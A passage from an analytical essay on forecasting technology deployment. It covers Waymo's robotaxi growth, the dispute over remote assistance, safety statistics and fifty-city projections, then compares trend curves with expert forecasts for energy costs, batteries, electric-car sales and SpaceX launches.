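Still, his 2018 table contrasts arbitrary stops with marked ones that work like bus stops, and Waymo's service is far closer to arbitrary stops. A car that takes passengers to most addresses in a large area, but sometimes stops down the street, fulfills the prediction in its ordinary sense. His date was therefore about eight years too late, unless the service doesn't count because people help the cars remotely, which is his other objection.

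### The dispute over remote assistance

Brooks argues that in 2018 a driverless car meant one that needed no human input after the passenger gave a destination. Remote staff advise Waymo's cars when the cars get stuck. In his 2025 scorecard, Brooks cited reports that this happened every one to two miles, and a year later he wrote that it was believed to happen every few miles. He thinks this help matters because robotaxis were supposed to save the cost of a driver, and a company that employs remote staff saves less.

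A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the cars could depend on human help. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and sent so many requests that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo paused the service and said it would change the software so that the cars could act more decisively.

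Waymo replies that its remote staff advise the cars but do not drive them. The cars start each request and can reject the answer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company has centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. Human Progress (2026) argues that this is too few people to be driving so many cars, and notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles.

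These figures imply that agents can spend little time on each ride. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride can take up at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time on average. But the cars could still be requesting help often. They drive about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for every hour an agent works. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could answer one every 2.8 miles. So Brooks may be right about how often the cars request help, even though Waymo is right that they do nearly all of the driving.

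Nobody outside the companies knows how often remote agents help the cars. Seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose it, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report also cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The count of 70 agents excludes the gig workers who, Brooks notes, earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

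Critics think Brooks has set a test that no company could pass. In the Hacker News discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader had heard that requests for remote help came more than 100 miles apart, and suspected that Brooks would not concede even if they came 1,000 miles apart. Brooks also departs from the usual vocabulary when he writes that Level 4 doesn't allow for this kind of help. Under SAE International's standard, a car that receives remote advice is still doing the driving itself.

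In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his definition to count services with remote assistance, but only for his prediction about fifty cities, which he expects to get right either way. If he applied the same rule to the rest of the table, the 2032 date would be wrong, and the first-taxi date probably would be too. He would then have been right about how slowly robotaxis would spread but too pessimistic about what a single service could do.

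### Rare situations and the march of nines

The obstacle sceptics named most often was rare situations, such as an overturned lorry or a workman waving a sign. Like Allyn-Feuer, Brooks wrote about such edge cases in 2017. In a report from the same year, quoted by Gizmodo, the consultancy McKinsey expected Level 4 cars within five years but warned that validating them might take years more, because engineers had to expose them to so many uncommon situations. McKinsey also expected companies to start in limited areas. This was a better forecast than most carmakers made. Brooks later thought that even he had focused on problems too far ahead, since fairly common features of city driving had been enough to cause the delay.

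Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, used the phrase "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview to explain why driverless cars take so long to develop. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, and he said that each further nine, to 99 percent and then 99.9 percent, takes the same amount of work. Around 2014, he had taken a faultless ride in an early Waymo car and thought the product was close.

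If each nine takes *T* years, then reducing the failure rate from *f*₀ to *f*₁ takes

*T* × log₁₀(*f*₀/*f*₁)

years. Karpathy recalled that Tesla had gained two or three nines in about five years, so *T* would be between 1.7 and 2.5. Suppose a demonstration car makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 miles. American drivers have about one reported injury per 1.3 million miles. Matching that rate means cutting failures by a factor of 13,000, or 4.1 nines, which would take between 7 and 10 years. From a demonstration in 2014, the car would be ready between 2021 and 2024.

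The result fits what happened, but the fit is only weak evidence that the method works. The starting rate is invented, and each tenfold change in it moves the date by about two years. Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had gained, and he gave no data to show that each one takes the same amount of work.

The model turns an obstacle into a trend. If each extra nine of reliability takes equally long to achieve, the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line, just as the logarithm of cost does under the generalised Moore's law. Someone with accurate failure rates from the mid-2010s could have fitted that line and extended it, provided the rates covered the same kinds of road throughout, because a company can also gain a nine by avoiding difficult streets. Remote assistance similarly lets a car carry passengers with fewer nines, because stopping to ask for help turns a possible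 crash into a delay.

### Proving that the cars are safe

Even a safe car may be hard to prove safe. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a fatality in any one mile, *F*, was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A car exactly as dangerous as that would complete *n* miles without a fatality with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the new car is at least as safe, this probability has to fall to 5 percent:

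(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / *F* ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. In later testimony, RAND, Kalra and Paddock's employer, used the 2015 rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the required distance is 267 million miles.

The 275 million miles must also include no deaths, whoever is at fault. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the cars would have to be in crashes that cause about 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for proving a 20 percent improvement on human drivers. It argues that such models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection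 doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial distribution.

Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had passed 200 million miles with no one driving. With no deaths, that distance would give 89 percent confidence that their fatality rate is below the national rate. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would take about 19 more weeks to pass the 275 million miles needed for 95 percent confidence. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorcycles, lorries and many roads that Waymo's cars don't use.

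Waymo had been selling rides for more than five years by then, so deployment did not require this kind of proof. A forecaster who listed it as a necessary step in 2016 would have predicted too late a date. Kalra and Paddock did not treat it as a necessary step. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide the proof, and called for other methods and for regulation that could adapt as evidence came in.

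Injuries are much more common than deaths, so companies can collect evidence about them sooner. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, by the same formula, a company needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo reports that, over 127 million miles, its cars had about a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers would have had. The company produced this figure itself, but the sample is large enough to be informative.

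### Cruise, permits, the pandemic and cost

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that the backlash after a crash by an unready car could stop the whole industry. Something close to this happened to Cruise, the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a person for tens of feet after a human-driven car had hit them. Brooks notes that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, citing injuries, traffic jams and interference with emergency crews. GM suspended Cruise's operations in late 2023 and closed the service for good in December 2024.

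The backlash stopped Cruise while the rest of the industry kept operating, so RAND identified a real risk but overstated how far it might reach. The backlash probably delayed the start of driverless service in a tenth city. Cruise had planned to expand to several of the places that Waymo opened later, and the two companies together might have reached ten cities sooner.

Permits held companies back to very different degrees. In 2023, California regulators postponed a vote on letting Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but they eventually gave permission. Tesla wanted to open in six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 but opened in none of them. Brooks attributes this to its failure to get permits, even for cars with an employee on board. An obstacle list with a single entry for "regulation" would not have shown this difference, since getting a permit depended partly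 on whether the company could convince the regulator that its cars were safe.

None of these forecasts mentioned a pandemic. Christiano considers Covid a major setback for ride services, though he doesn't blame it for his loss. Brooks doesn't accept it as an excuse for anyone. He argues that forecasts are too optimistic because people leave out unexpected events, and that Covid was one of many such events. That seems right as a rule for scoring forecasts. A forecaster in 2016 could not have listed Covid, but could have noticed that large projects usually run late and allowed for delays of unknown cause.

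Cost was on Brooks's list from the start. He wrote in 2018 that a key sign to watch for was sensors becoming cheap enough for people to put on cars they also drove themselves. In December 2020 Uber, which had once hoped that driverless cars would make it profitable, gave away its self-driving division along with $400 million in cash. In October 2025 Karpathy thought that Waymo still had so few cars because they did not yet pay for themselves. Waymo had solved enough of the driving problem to open in ten metropolitan areas, but it had only 3,000 vehicles, an average of 300 in each area.

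## Can a growth trend forecast how fast robotaxis spread?

Since 2024, forecasters have had a series of robotaxi ride counts to extend, so they can try both methods on the same question and check the answers within months. One suitable question is whether Waymo will provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Waymo (2025) wrote in its December year-end review that it was on a path to do so.

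### Extending the ride count

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, has given investors most of the published counts. He gave one in Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) and larger ones in Pichai (2024), Pichai (2025) and *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). Two more appear in *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) and Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Oh (2026) dates the start of the series to May 2024 and cites a company post from late March 2026 for the first report of 500,000. The latest count is in Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), published on 3 December.

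| Date | Rides a week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Oh |
| July 2024 | Well over 50,000 | Alphabet |
| August 2024 | Over 100,000 | Mathews |
| October 2024 | Over 150,000 | Pichai |
| April 2025 | Over 250,000 | Pichai |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | Waymo |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | Oh |
| April 2026 | Over 500,000 | Pichai |
| December 2026 | Over 500,000 | Infobae |

Most of these figures are lower bounds. "Over 400,000" could mean 401,000 or 490,000, so the apparent jump of 100,000 in seven weeks early in 2026 may reflect when the company chose to announce a round number.

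The count rose tenfold between May 2024 and late March 2026, or in about 22.5 months. If the growth was exponential, the doubling time was

22.5 × ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 6.8 months

One more doubling would bring Waymo to a million rides a week in the second half of October 2026, a little over two months before its deadline. The two dates roughly agree, but this is weak evidence for either, because Waymo's managers may have set the deadline by extending the same trend.

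A single exponential curve also fits the series badly. It passes through about 160,000 weekly rides in April 2025, when the real count was already above 250,000. Rides had grown fivefold in the year to that month, doubling about every five months, but the next doubling, from 250,000 to 500,000, took 11 months. At that later pace, weekly rides would reach a million in late February 2027. If growth had become linear, with about 23,000 weekly rides added each month, the date would be January 2028. The choice of curve moves the forecast by about 15 months, and in spring 2026 a forecaster had little basis for choosing except that growth had already slowed.

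### What happened after April

Waymo has not given a higher weekly ride count since spring. In the July *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) mentioned a new Waymo vehicle but gave no ride count. According to FutureSearch (2026), an AI forecasting service, Alphabet gave no weekly figure in October either, and a Waymo spokesperson repeated "over half a million" on 17 November.

"Over half a million" rides a week could mean 800,000. California's figures allow a better estimate, because robotaxi companies report their rides to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts the state's September total at about 357,000 a week. In April, California's peak of about 330,000 was roughly two thirds of the national count. If the share was the same in September, the national total was about 540,000, and probably somewhat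 higher because Waymo had been opening in other states.

Counting cars gives a second estimate. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown of at least 3,800 cars, with more than 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. That implies at most about 170 rides per car per week in California. If cars elsewhere were as busy, which is doubtful in newly opened cities, the national total would be about 650,000 rides per week. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000.

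Herger's own estimate of 4 million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week, is much too high. It starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but all of California averaged less than 1.3 million a month in July and August.

By late September, the curve that doubles every 6.8 months had reached about 920,000, the 11-month curve had reached 730,000, and the straight line had reached about 640,000. Only the straight line falls between the two estimates from California's figures. Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of one million. FutureSearch's median forecast for the next figure Alphabet reports, early in 2027, is 650,000, with only a 10 percent chance of more than 880,000.

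### The same months as a list of obstacles

In spring 2026, a forecaster listing the obstacles to a million rides a week could have started with the number of cars. In February, Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week with 3,000 cars, or 133 per car. At that rate, a million rides would take 7,500 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, so the company seems to have made a similar calculation.

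According to FutureSearch, Waymo had 3,871 cars in June and 4,488 in November, a gain of just over 120 a month. Even at California's September rate of 170 rides per car per week, 4,488 cars could provide only about 760,000 rides a week. Someone who had checked the deliveries over the summer could therefore have predicted, without knowing about any of the year's accidents or disputes, that Waymo would miss the target. This calculation also extends a trend, in this case the number of cars, which limits how many rides Waymo can give.

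Freeways would have been harder for a forecaster to handle. In April 2025, Pichai listed freeway driving as something Waymo was still working on. By May 2026 Waymo was selling freeway rides in several cities, so a forecaster would have crossed freeway driving off the list of obstacles, but it then became an obstacle again two more times.

The Miami Herald reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in early May because a software defect had led some of them to drive into flooded roads. According to Tolomia (2026), Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide on 21 May while it worked on how the cars handle construction zones. It also stopped all service in Atlanta, and in Dallas and Houston ahead of storms. Freeway rides began to return at the end of July.

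On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it sold them, but kept operating on city streets.

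Two recalls followed, each covering all 4,488 cars. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes one as a response to 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo had no software fix yet and was keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerned a crash in May, when a car drove on after losing sight of a police officer who had waved it to a stop. Waymo had already fixed that with a software update. Neither recall took cars off city streets, so a forecaster who counted each recall as a halt in service would have been too pessimistic.

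An obstacle list usually treats a condition as settled once the company has met it. Waymo's year suggests that forecasters should also estimate the chance that each condition stays met. If a forecaster sees a 25 percent chance in any half-year that a regulator or the company stops robotaxis from using freeways, the chance of a full year without an interruption to freeway service is 0.75², or about 56 percent.

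Regulatory approval had the clearest effect on launch dates. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California* (2026) reported in July that a state agency's late decision was keeping Waymo out of parts of northern and southern California and preventing it from charging Californians for rides in its new car, the Ojai. The Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion in mid-August, and Waymo opened in San Diego on 1 September. The cars and software were evidently ready, so the launch date depended on the permit.

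Waymo sometimes goes from mapping a city to selling rides there in a few months, according to Claims Journal (2026), but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. In April 2025, Pichai said Washington, DC, would open in 2026 alongside Miami. Miami opened in January, but Washington was still not among Waymo's 15 cities in early December. The most likely reason seems to be the lack of rules.

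Staffing appears to have held Waymo back less, though the evidence is thin. Stumpf points out that a larger fleet needs more people to clean and charge the cars and to help them remotely. California's figures show that remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter, or about one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so Waymo's need for staff seems to grow with the distance its cars drive, with or without passengers. The count may leave out requests that staff answered while a car kept moving, so it doesn't settle whether Brooks is right that the cars request help every few miles.

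Money was not an immediate limit. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. But Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Lenders and shareholders will eventually want those losses to end.

### What California's figures reveal about causes

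Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter, 3 percent fewer than in the second. Hubbard calculates that July and August averaged about 288,000 rides a week, compared with 315,000 in June. September was the busiest month on record, 50 percent above September 2025. At 50 percent a year, rides double every 20 or 21 months, about three times the doubling time in the national series. Much of the national growth must therefore have come from starting service in new places rather than from filling more cars in existing ones, and it will slow if expansion to new places slows.

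The freeway pause may not have caused the summer dip in rides, although the two coincided and rides recovered after the freeways reopened. The average trip grew from 3.93 to 4.25 miles between the two quarters, even though freeways were closed for all of July and reopened only gradually after that. Something else was lengthening trips, possibly airport rides or a larger service area. Summer may also be a slow season, but we can't check this against the previous year because protests in Los Angeles reduced rides then.

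It would be better to compare districts that had freeway routes with districts that didn't, but outsiders can't do this because the regulator blacks out the number of trips in each district. The November bar is a second chance to see whether rides fall when freeways close, although storms also stopped Bay Area service for about two days that month.

The sharpest change was in the share of miles Waymo's cars drove in California with no rider on board, which rose from 41.1 percent to 47.9 percent in one quarter, while total miles grew 18 percent. Hubbard suggests three explanations, all of which fit the data: the fleet grew faster than demand, Waymo was using cars to prepare for new territory, or the freeway closure left the cars badly distributed.

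Waymo let its cars in California drive much further without passengers that summer, which makes a shortage of cars a less likely explanation for the fall in rides there. Nationally, the fleet was too small to provide a million rides, but California's rides fell for some other reason while the number of cars was still growing. A forecaster who relied only on vehicle deliveries would have been right about the national target but would not have predicted the fall in California.

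### Tesla and Baidu

Waymo's growth data covers only one company, and its rivals are at very different stages. In spring 2026 Tesla's robotaxis ran only in Austin, and only a limited number operated without an employee on board, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Stumpf wrote in October that Tesla was nowhere near Waymo's scale. A forecaster has almost no trend to extend for Tesla, and would have to rely on the company's announced dates or a list of what it lacks.

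In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about what Waymo had reported six months earlier. Waymo's growth therefore probably didn't depend on something unique to the company. But Chinese cities have their own rules and much cheaper taxis, so Baidu's growth rate is a poor guide to how quickly American cities will open to robotaxis.

### When will robotaxis reach fifty cities?

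Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxi services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In August 2026 he marked the prediction correct ahead of time. He expected Waymo to double to ten cities in 2026 and could not see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027.

Brooks's count was out of date. Waymo had 11 cities by April, 14 by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 by October. It now needs to grow by a factor of 3.3 in 2027, rather than five. That would still take 35 openings in one year, and Hong found only 15 more American cities listed as "up next" on Waymo's website. Brooks's conclusion is probably right, even though his arithmetic was too pessimistic.

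Estimating when it will happen takes more work. Waymo will have gone from 5 cities at the end of 2025 to 15 at the end of 2026 if it opens no more in December. A straight line adds 10 cities a year and reaches 50 in mid-2030. An exponential curve triples the count every year and reaches 50 in early 2028, but by that September it would include all 100 cities, some of which are in places that may not allow the service. A logistic curve is more suitable because its ceiling can be set to the number of cities where the law will allow the service.

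The ceiling depends on what counts as a city. Waymo and Brooks both count urban areas, so Phoenix and its suburbs are one city. The 100 largest cities in the 2020 census lie in about 72 such areas. About 29 of these are in the eight states where Waymo already operates, including the 15 it serves. Nobody has a reliable list of which of the other 43 will allow driverless taxis by 2030, so the forecast uses three cases, in which the law bars the service from none, a quarter or half of them.

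If *N* is the number of areas served and *L* is the ceiling, then on a logistic curve ln(*N*/(*L* − *N*)) rises by the same amount, *r*, every year. With a quarter of the 43 areas closed, *L* is 61. Going from 5 to 15 areas in 2026 gives

*r* = ln(15/46) − ln(5/56) ≈ 1.30

and the time from 15 areas to 50 is

(ln(50/11) − ln(15/46)) / 1.30 ≈ 2.0 years

which is January 2029. Waymo opened several cities at once in 2026, so the pace that year may be unusual. The slower alternative uses the growth from two areas in mid-2024 to 15 at the end of 2026.

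| Areas in other states closed by law | Ceiling | Fifty areas at 2026's pace | Fifty areas at the pace since mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | September 2028 | June 2029 |
| A quarter | 61 | January 2029 | November 2029 |
| Half | 51 | July 2030 | February 2032 |

In this table, state law matters more than the growth rate. If half of the other areas stay closed to robotaxis, Waymo has to serve nearly every area where they are legal, even ones as small as Laredo and Lubbock in Texas, and adding the last few takes years.

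If the middle case has a 50 percent chance, the other two have 25 percent each, and the two growth rates are equally likely, the chance of fifty areas by the end of 2029 is 75 percent. That estimate leaves out obstacles that aren't on the list, such as a crash like the one that ended Cruise's service. Adding a one in three chance of losing two years to such an event lowers the chance to 50 percent by the end of 2029 and puts it at 83 percent by the end of 2031. These weights are judgments, and a reader who thinks legislatures will move faster can change them.

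Both figures still seem too high. The curve assumes that Waymo will want to serve every area that permits it, but a company losing money may see little reason to open in Fort Wayne or Anchorage. Waymo has also fallen behind its plans. In February it was preparing for over 20 more cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo, but by December it had opened in only nine. If it opens in the 15 cities on its list at a similar rate, it will add about seven in 2027, while the middle case requires at least 12. Allowing for both problems, a reasonable forecast is 2 percent before 2028, 35 percent by the end of 2029 and 65 percent by the end of 2031.

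The answer changes if every city on the census list counts separately. About 38 of the 100 largest, including Mesa, Long Beach and Fort Worth, lie in the 15 areas that Waymo partly serves, so the company could add many cities by widening its existing service areas. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that it widened service in five markets within a week in October. If Waymo extended service to the outer suburbs of all 15 areas, it would need only 12 more cities to reach fifty. It is unlikely to do that in a single year, since its Dallas service covered only about 50 square miles in September, but on this count the chance of fifty cities before 2028 is perhaps 10 percent.

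## Which technologies suit which method

A method that works for robotaxis could fail for reactors or rockets. A few researchers have compared methods across several technologies or scored large collections of old forecasts. Most of this evidence concerns cost or technical readiness rather than deployment, but it helps show when each method fails.

### Curves against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They checked expert and model-based forecasts for each of six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the technologies as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen. The expert forecasts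 came from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. The researchers made the model-based forecasts from past starting dates, using four statistical models based on Wright's law or Moore's law.

The models did better than the experts. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true cost nine times in ten, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods were usually too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think this happened because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect and the experts didn't anticipate.

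Six technologies are a small sample. If the two methods were equally good and the six results were independent, there would still be an 11 percent chance that the models came closer on at least five. The results aren't independent, because the same climate policies affected several of the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports the researchers' warning against concluding that models do better in most cases. No forecast in the comparison covered more than ten years. Models also need years of recorded costs, so experts are often the only source of forecasts for emerging technologies.

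Expert elicitation also differs from obstacle analysis. A specialist estimating the future cost of offshore wind might extend a remembered trend, work through the engineering problems or rely on a general impression, and the survey may record only the number. Meng and colleagues showed that fitted curves beat experts' judgments of cost, but they did not test curves against lists of obstacles. No one seems to have tested obstacle lists on a similar scale.

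Surveys of wind power specialists show how quickly such judgments can become outdated. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) found that costs had fallen far more in five years than experts had predicted in 2015. According to Berkeley Lab's *Experts predictions for future wind energy costs drop significantly* (2021), the 140 experts in the new survey expected future costs to be half what the earlier group had predicted.

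Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, suggests a social reason for such caution in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*. He says experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. If he is right, some experts forecast higher costs than they privately expect, an error that a fitted curve avoids.

### Forecasts of truck batteries

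Link, Stephan and colleagues, in *Rapidly declining costs of truck batteries and fuel cells*, collected 1,104 estimates of present and future battery costs for heavy trucks from 200 studies. A curve through these estimates falls to about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Hoekstra and Alkemade (2025), in *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, point out that market prices for battery packs had already reached roughly that level in 2024.

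The two prices measure different things, so the forecasts may not be as slow as the 26-year gap suggests. Link and colleagues adjusted every estimate to the price a truck maker would pay for a complete system, including a 35 percent profit mark-up. The market price is an average over many uses, and it was still $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). Truck batteries must also last more than a million kilometres.

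How the forecasts changed over time is better evidence, because it compares estimates of the same thing. Hoekstra and Alkemade found that later studies tended to give lower forecasts for any given year, and that the forecasts fell roughly in line with the learning curve. Forecasters seem to have accounted for each price fall after it happened without allowing enough for the next one. Prices fell from $1,474 in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, who heads clean transport research at the analysis firm BloombergNEF. That is an average fall of 16 percent a year.

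Link and colleagues found that estimates in academic papers fell substantially between 2010 and 2023, while those from analysts, consultancies and companies needed only minor revisions. The industry estimates were also lower, at €141 for 2030 compared with €178 in the academic papers. Link and colleagues suggest that people in the industry see confidential prices, while academics may cite old figures and wait a long time for publication. The sources closest to the market seem to have been the most useful for batteries, which were already on sale, so these sources knew what customers were paying. Carmakers' announcements about driverless cars, by contrast, were far too optimistic.

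This collection isn't a clean test of trends against experts either, because some of the 200 studies used learning curves. In Hoekstra and Alkemade's own curve, prices fall by 28 percent with each doubling of production. The curve fits past prices almost perfectly, but a good fit is weaker evidence than a hindcast. They forecast $91 in 2030 and $27 in 2050. They also check the curve against a list of obstacles and accept that $27 would require different battery chemistries, but they say companies are already developing most of these.

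### When costs rise

Experts can also be too optimistic, as with the American forecasts of nuclear costs, which were about three times too low. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, found that forecasters had more recently overestimated how far nuclear costs would fall and underestimated the fall for offshore wind. Lowering all expert cost forecasts would therefore make some of them worse. Nuclear costs had been rising, so extending that trend would have given a less optimistic forecast than the experts gave.

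A similar conflict over geothermal power, which uses underground heat, is still unresolved. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, listed all 514 geothermal plants built over seventy years and found costs for 206 of them. The cost of a plant had risen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the world's capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3 to 41 percent. In 2024 the International Energy Agency had projected from expert elicitation that costs could fall by as much as 80 percent by 2035.

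The researchers interviewed 51 specialists to find out why costs had risen. Developers had used the hottest and most accessible sites first, and every new site needed its own design. Rules differed even between neighbouring towns, and much of the drilling skill stayed with local crews. These obstacles help a forecaster judge whether the trend will continue. Newer systems that fracture the rock or circulate fluid through closed wells could open up more sites, but the researchers doubt that the costs of these systems will fall worldwide as quickly as those of other renewables.

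The same paper shows why a record's length in years can be misleading. Researchers recommend fitting an experience curve to data covering at least three doublings of capacity. A popular set of geothermal data begins in 2008 but covers only 0.3 doublings. Three doublings take less than nine years if a technology's capacity grows by 27 percent a year, as solar's did in 2025, but more than a century at 2 percent a year.

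### Cheap batteries and few electric cars

American electric-car sales show how a forecaster can be right about cost and wrong about deployment. In 2018 Brooks predicted that battery-electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027. He recalls that people on Twitter called him a pessimist, but he now thinks he was an extreme optimist. Cox Automotive's *Q4 2025 EV sales report commentary* puts the share at 7.8 percent in 2025, down from 8.1 percent the year before. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, puts it at 6 percent in the first half of 2026, and AutoSpies' *The Tesla Numbers Are In* gives about 6.4 percent for the third quarter.

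Batteries had become cheap over the same period. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) gives an average of $99 per kilowatt-hour for packs in electric cars, the second year in a row below $100. Most cars Americans buy are still not electric, so a correct forecast of battery prices would not have been enough to predict electric car sales.

One reason is that American carmakers pay more than the world price for batteries. Packs in North America cost about $121 per kilowatt-hour on average, 44 percent more than in China, and their price fell by only 4 percent in 2025. The battery is also only part of the cost of a car, and Claims Journal reports that relatively high prices still put off many Americans who want an electric car.

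Federal policy also affected sales. Tax credits for buyers ended on 30 September 2025, and people hurried to buy before then. According to the EIA, the electric share reached a record 12 percent that month, then fell by about half. In Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily, 89 percent of new cars in 2024 were fully electric. Norwegians and Americans could buy cars with much the same battery technology, so the difference must come largely from policy and other local conditions.

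Extending the sales trend would have produced too high a forecast. In Brooks's quarterly figures, the share rose from 5.3 percent at the start of 2022 to 8.1 percent at the end of 2023, growing about 27 percent a year. At that rate it would reach 30 percent in spring 2029, but by late 2026 the actual share was lower than in 2023.

BloombergNEF also cut its forecast for the electric share in 2030 from 48 to 27 percent after the change in policy, according to Investor.bg's *Електромобилите щурмуват отчаяно САЩ преди края на федералните стимули*, a Bulgarian report of a Bloomberg story. An analyst at Cox Automotive suggested that the share could reach 25 percent. Reaching that level from 6.4 percent would take growth of about 40 percent a year, which looks unlikely without new subsidies or a long period of expensive petrol.

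A forecaster in 2022 could not have known that Congress would end the credits, but could have noticed that sales depended on a law that a later Congress might repeal, and estimated the probability of repeal. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* argues that small products such as electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels can spread faster than large power plants, but that their growth is especially hard to project because it depends on many non-technical conditions that vary between countries. Their adoption can therefore be hard to predict even when their cost is predictable.

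### Two rockets from one company

The growth in SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches surprised Brooks. He calculates that launches grew 38 percent a year for eight years, a rate he considers very high for any complex technology.

In January 2018, a trend forecaster would have expected growth in Falcon 9 launches but would have struggled to say how much. The rocket had flown 46 times in about eight years. A straight line gives a total of 92 flights by 2026. An exponential curve that rises from 1 flight to 46 in the first eight years rises 46-fold again in the next eight, to 2,116. The actual total was 582. An obstacle forecaster might have concluded that there would be too few customers for hundreds of launches, without foreseeing how much of the demand SpaceX would create itself.

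Brooks also made predictions about SpaceX's next rocket, now called Starship. He thought they were much more cautious than the company's own dates, but they still proved too optimistic, and Starship had not reached orbit by January 2026. SpaceX developed both rockets, so the company's general ability can't explain the difference. When Brooks made his predictions, Falcon 9 was already in regular use and Starship had never flown, so forecasters had a launch count to extend only for Falcon 9.

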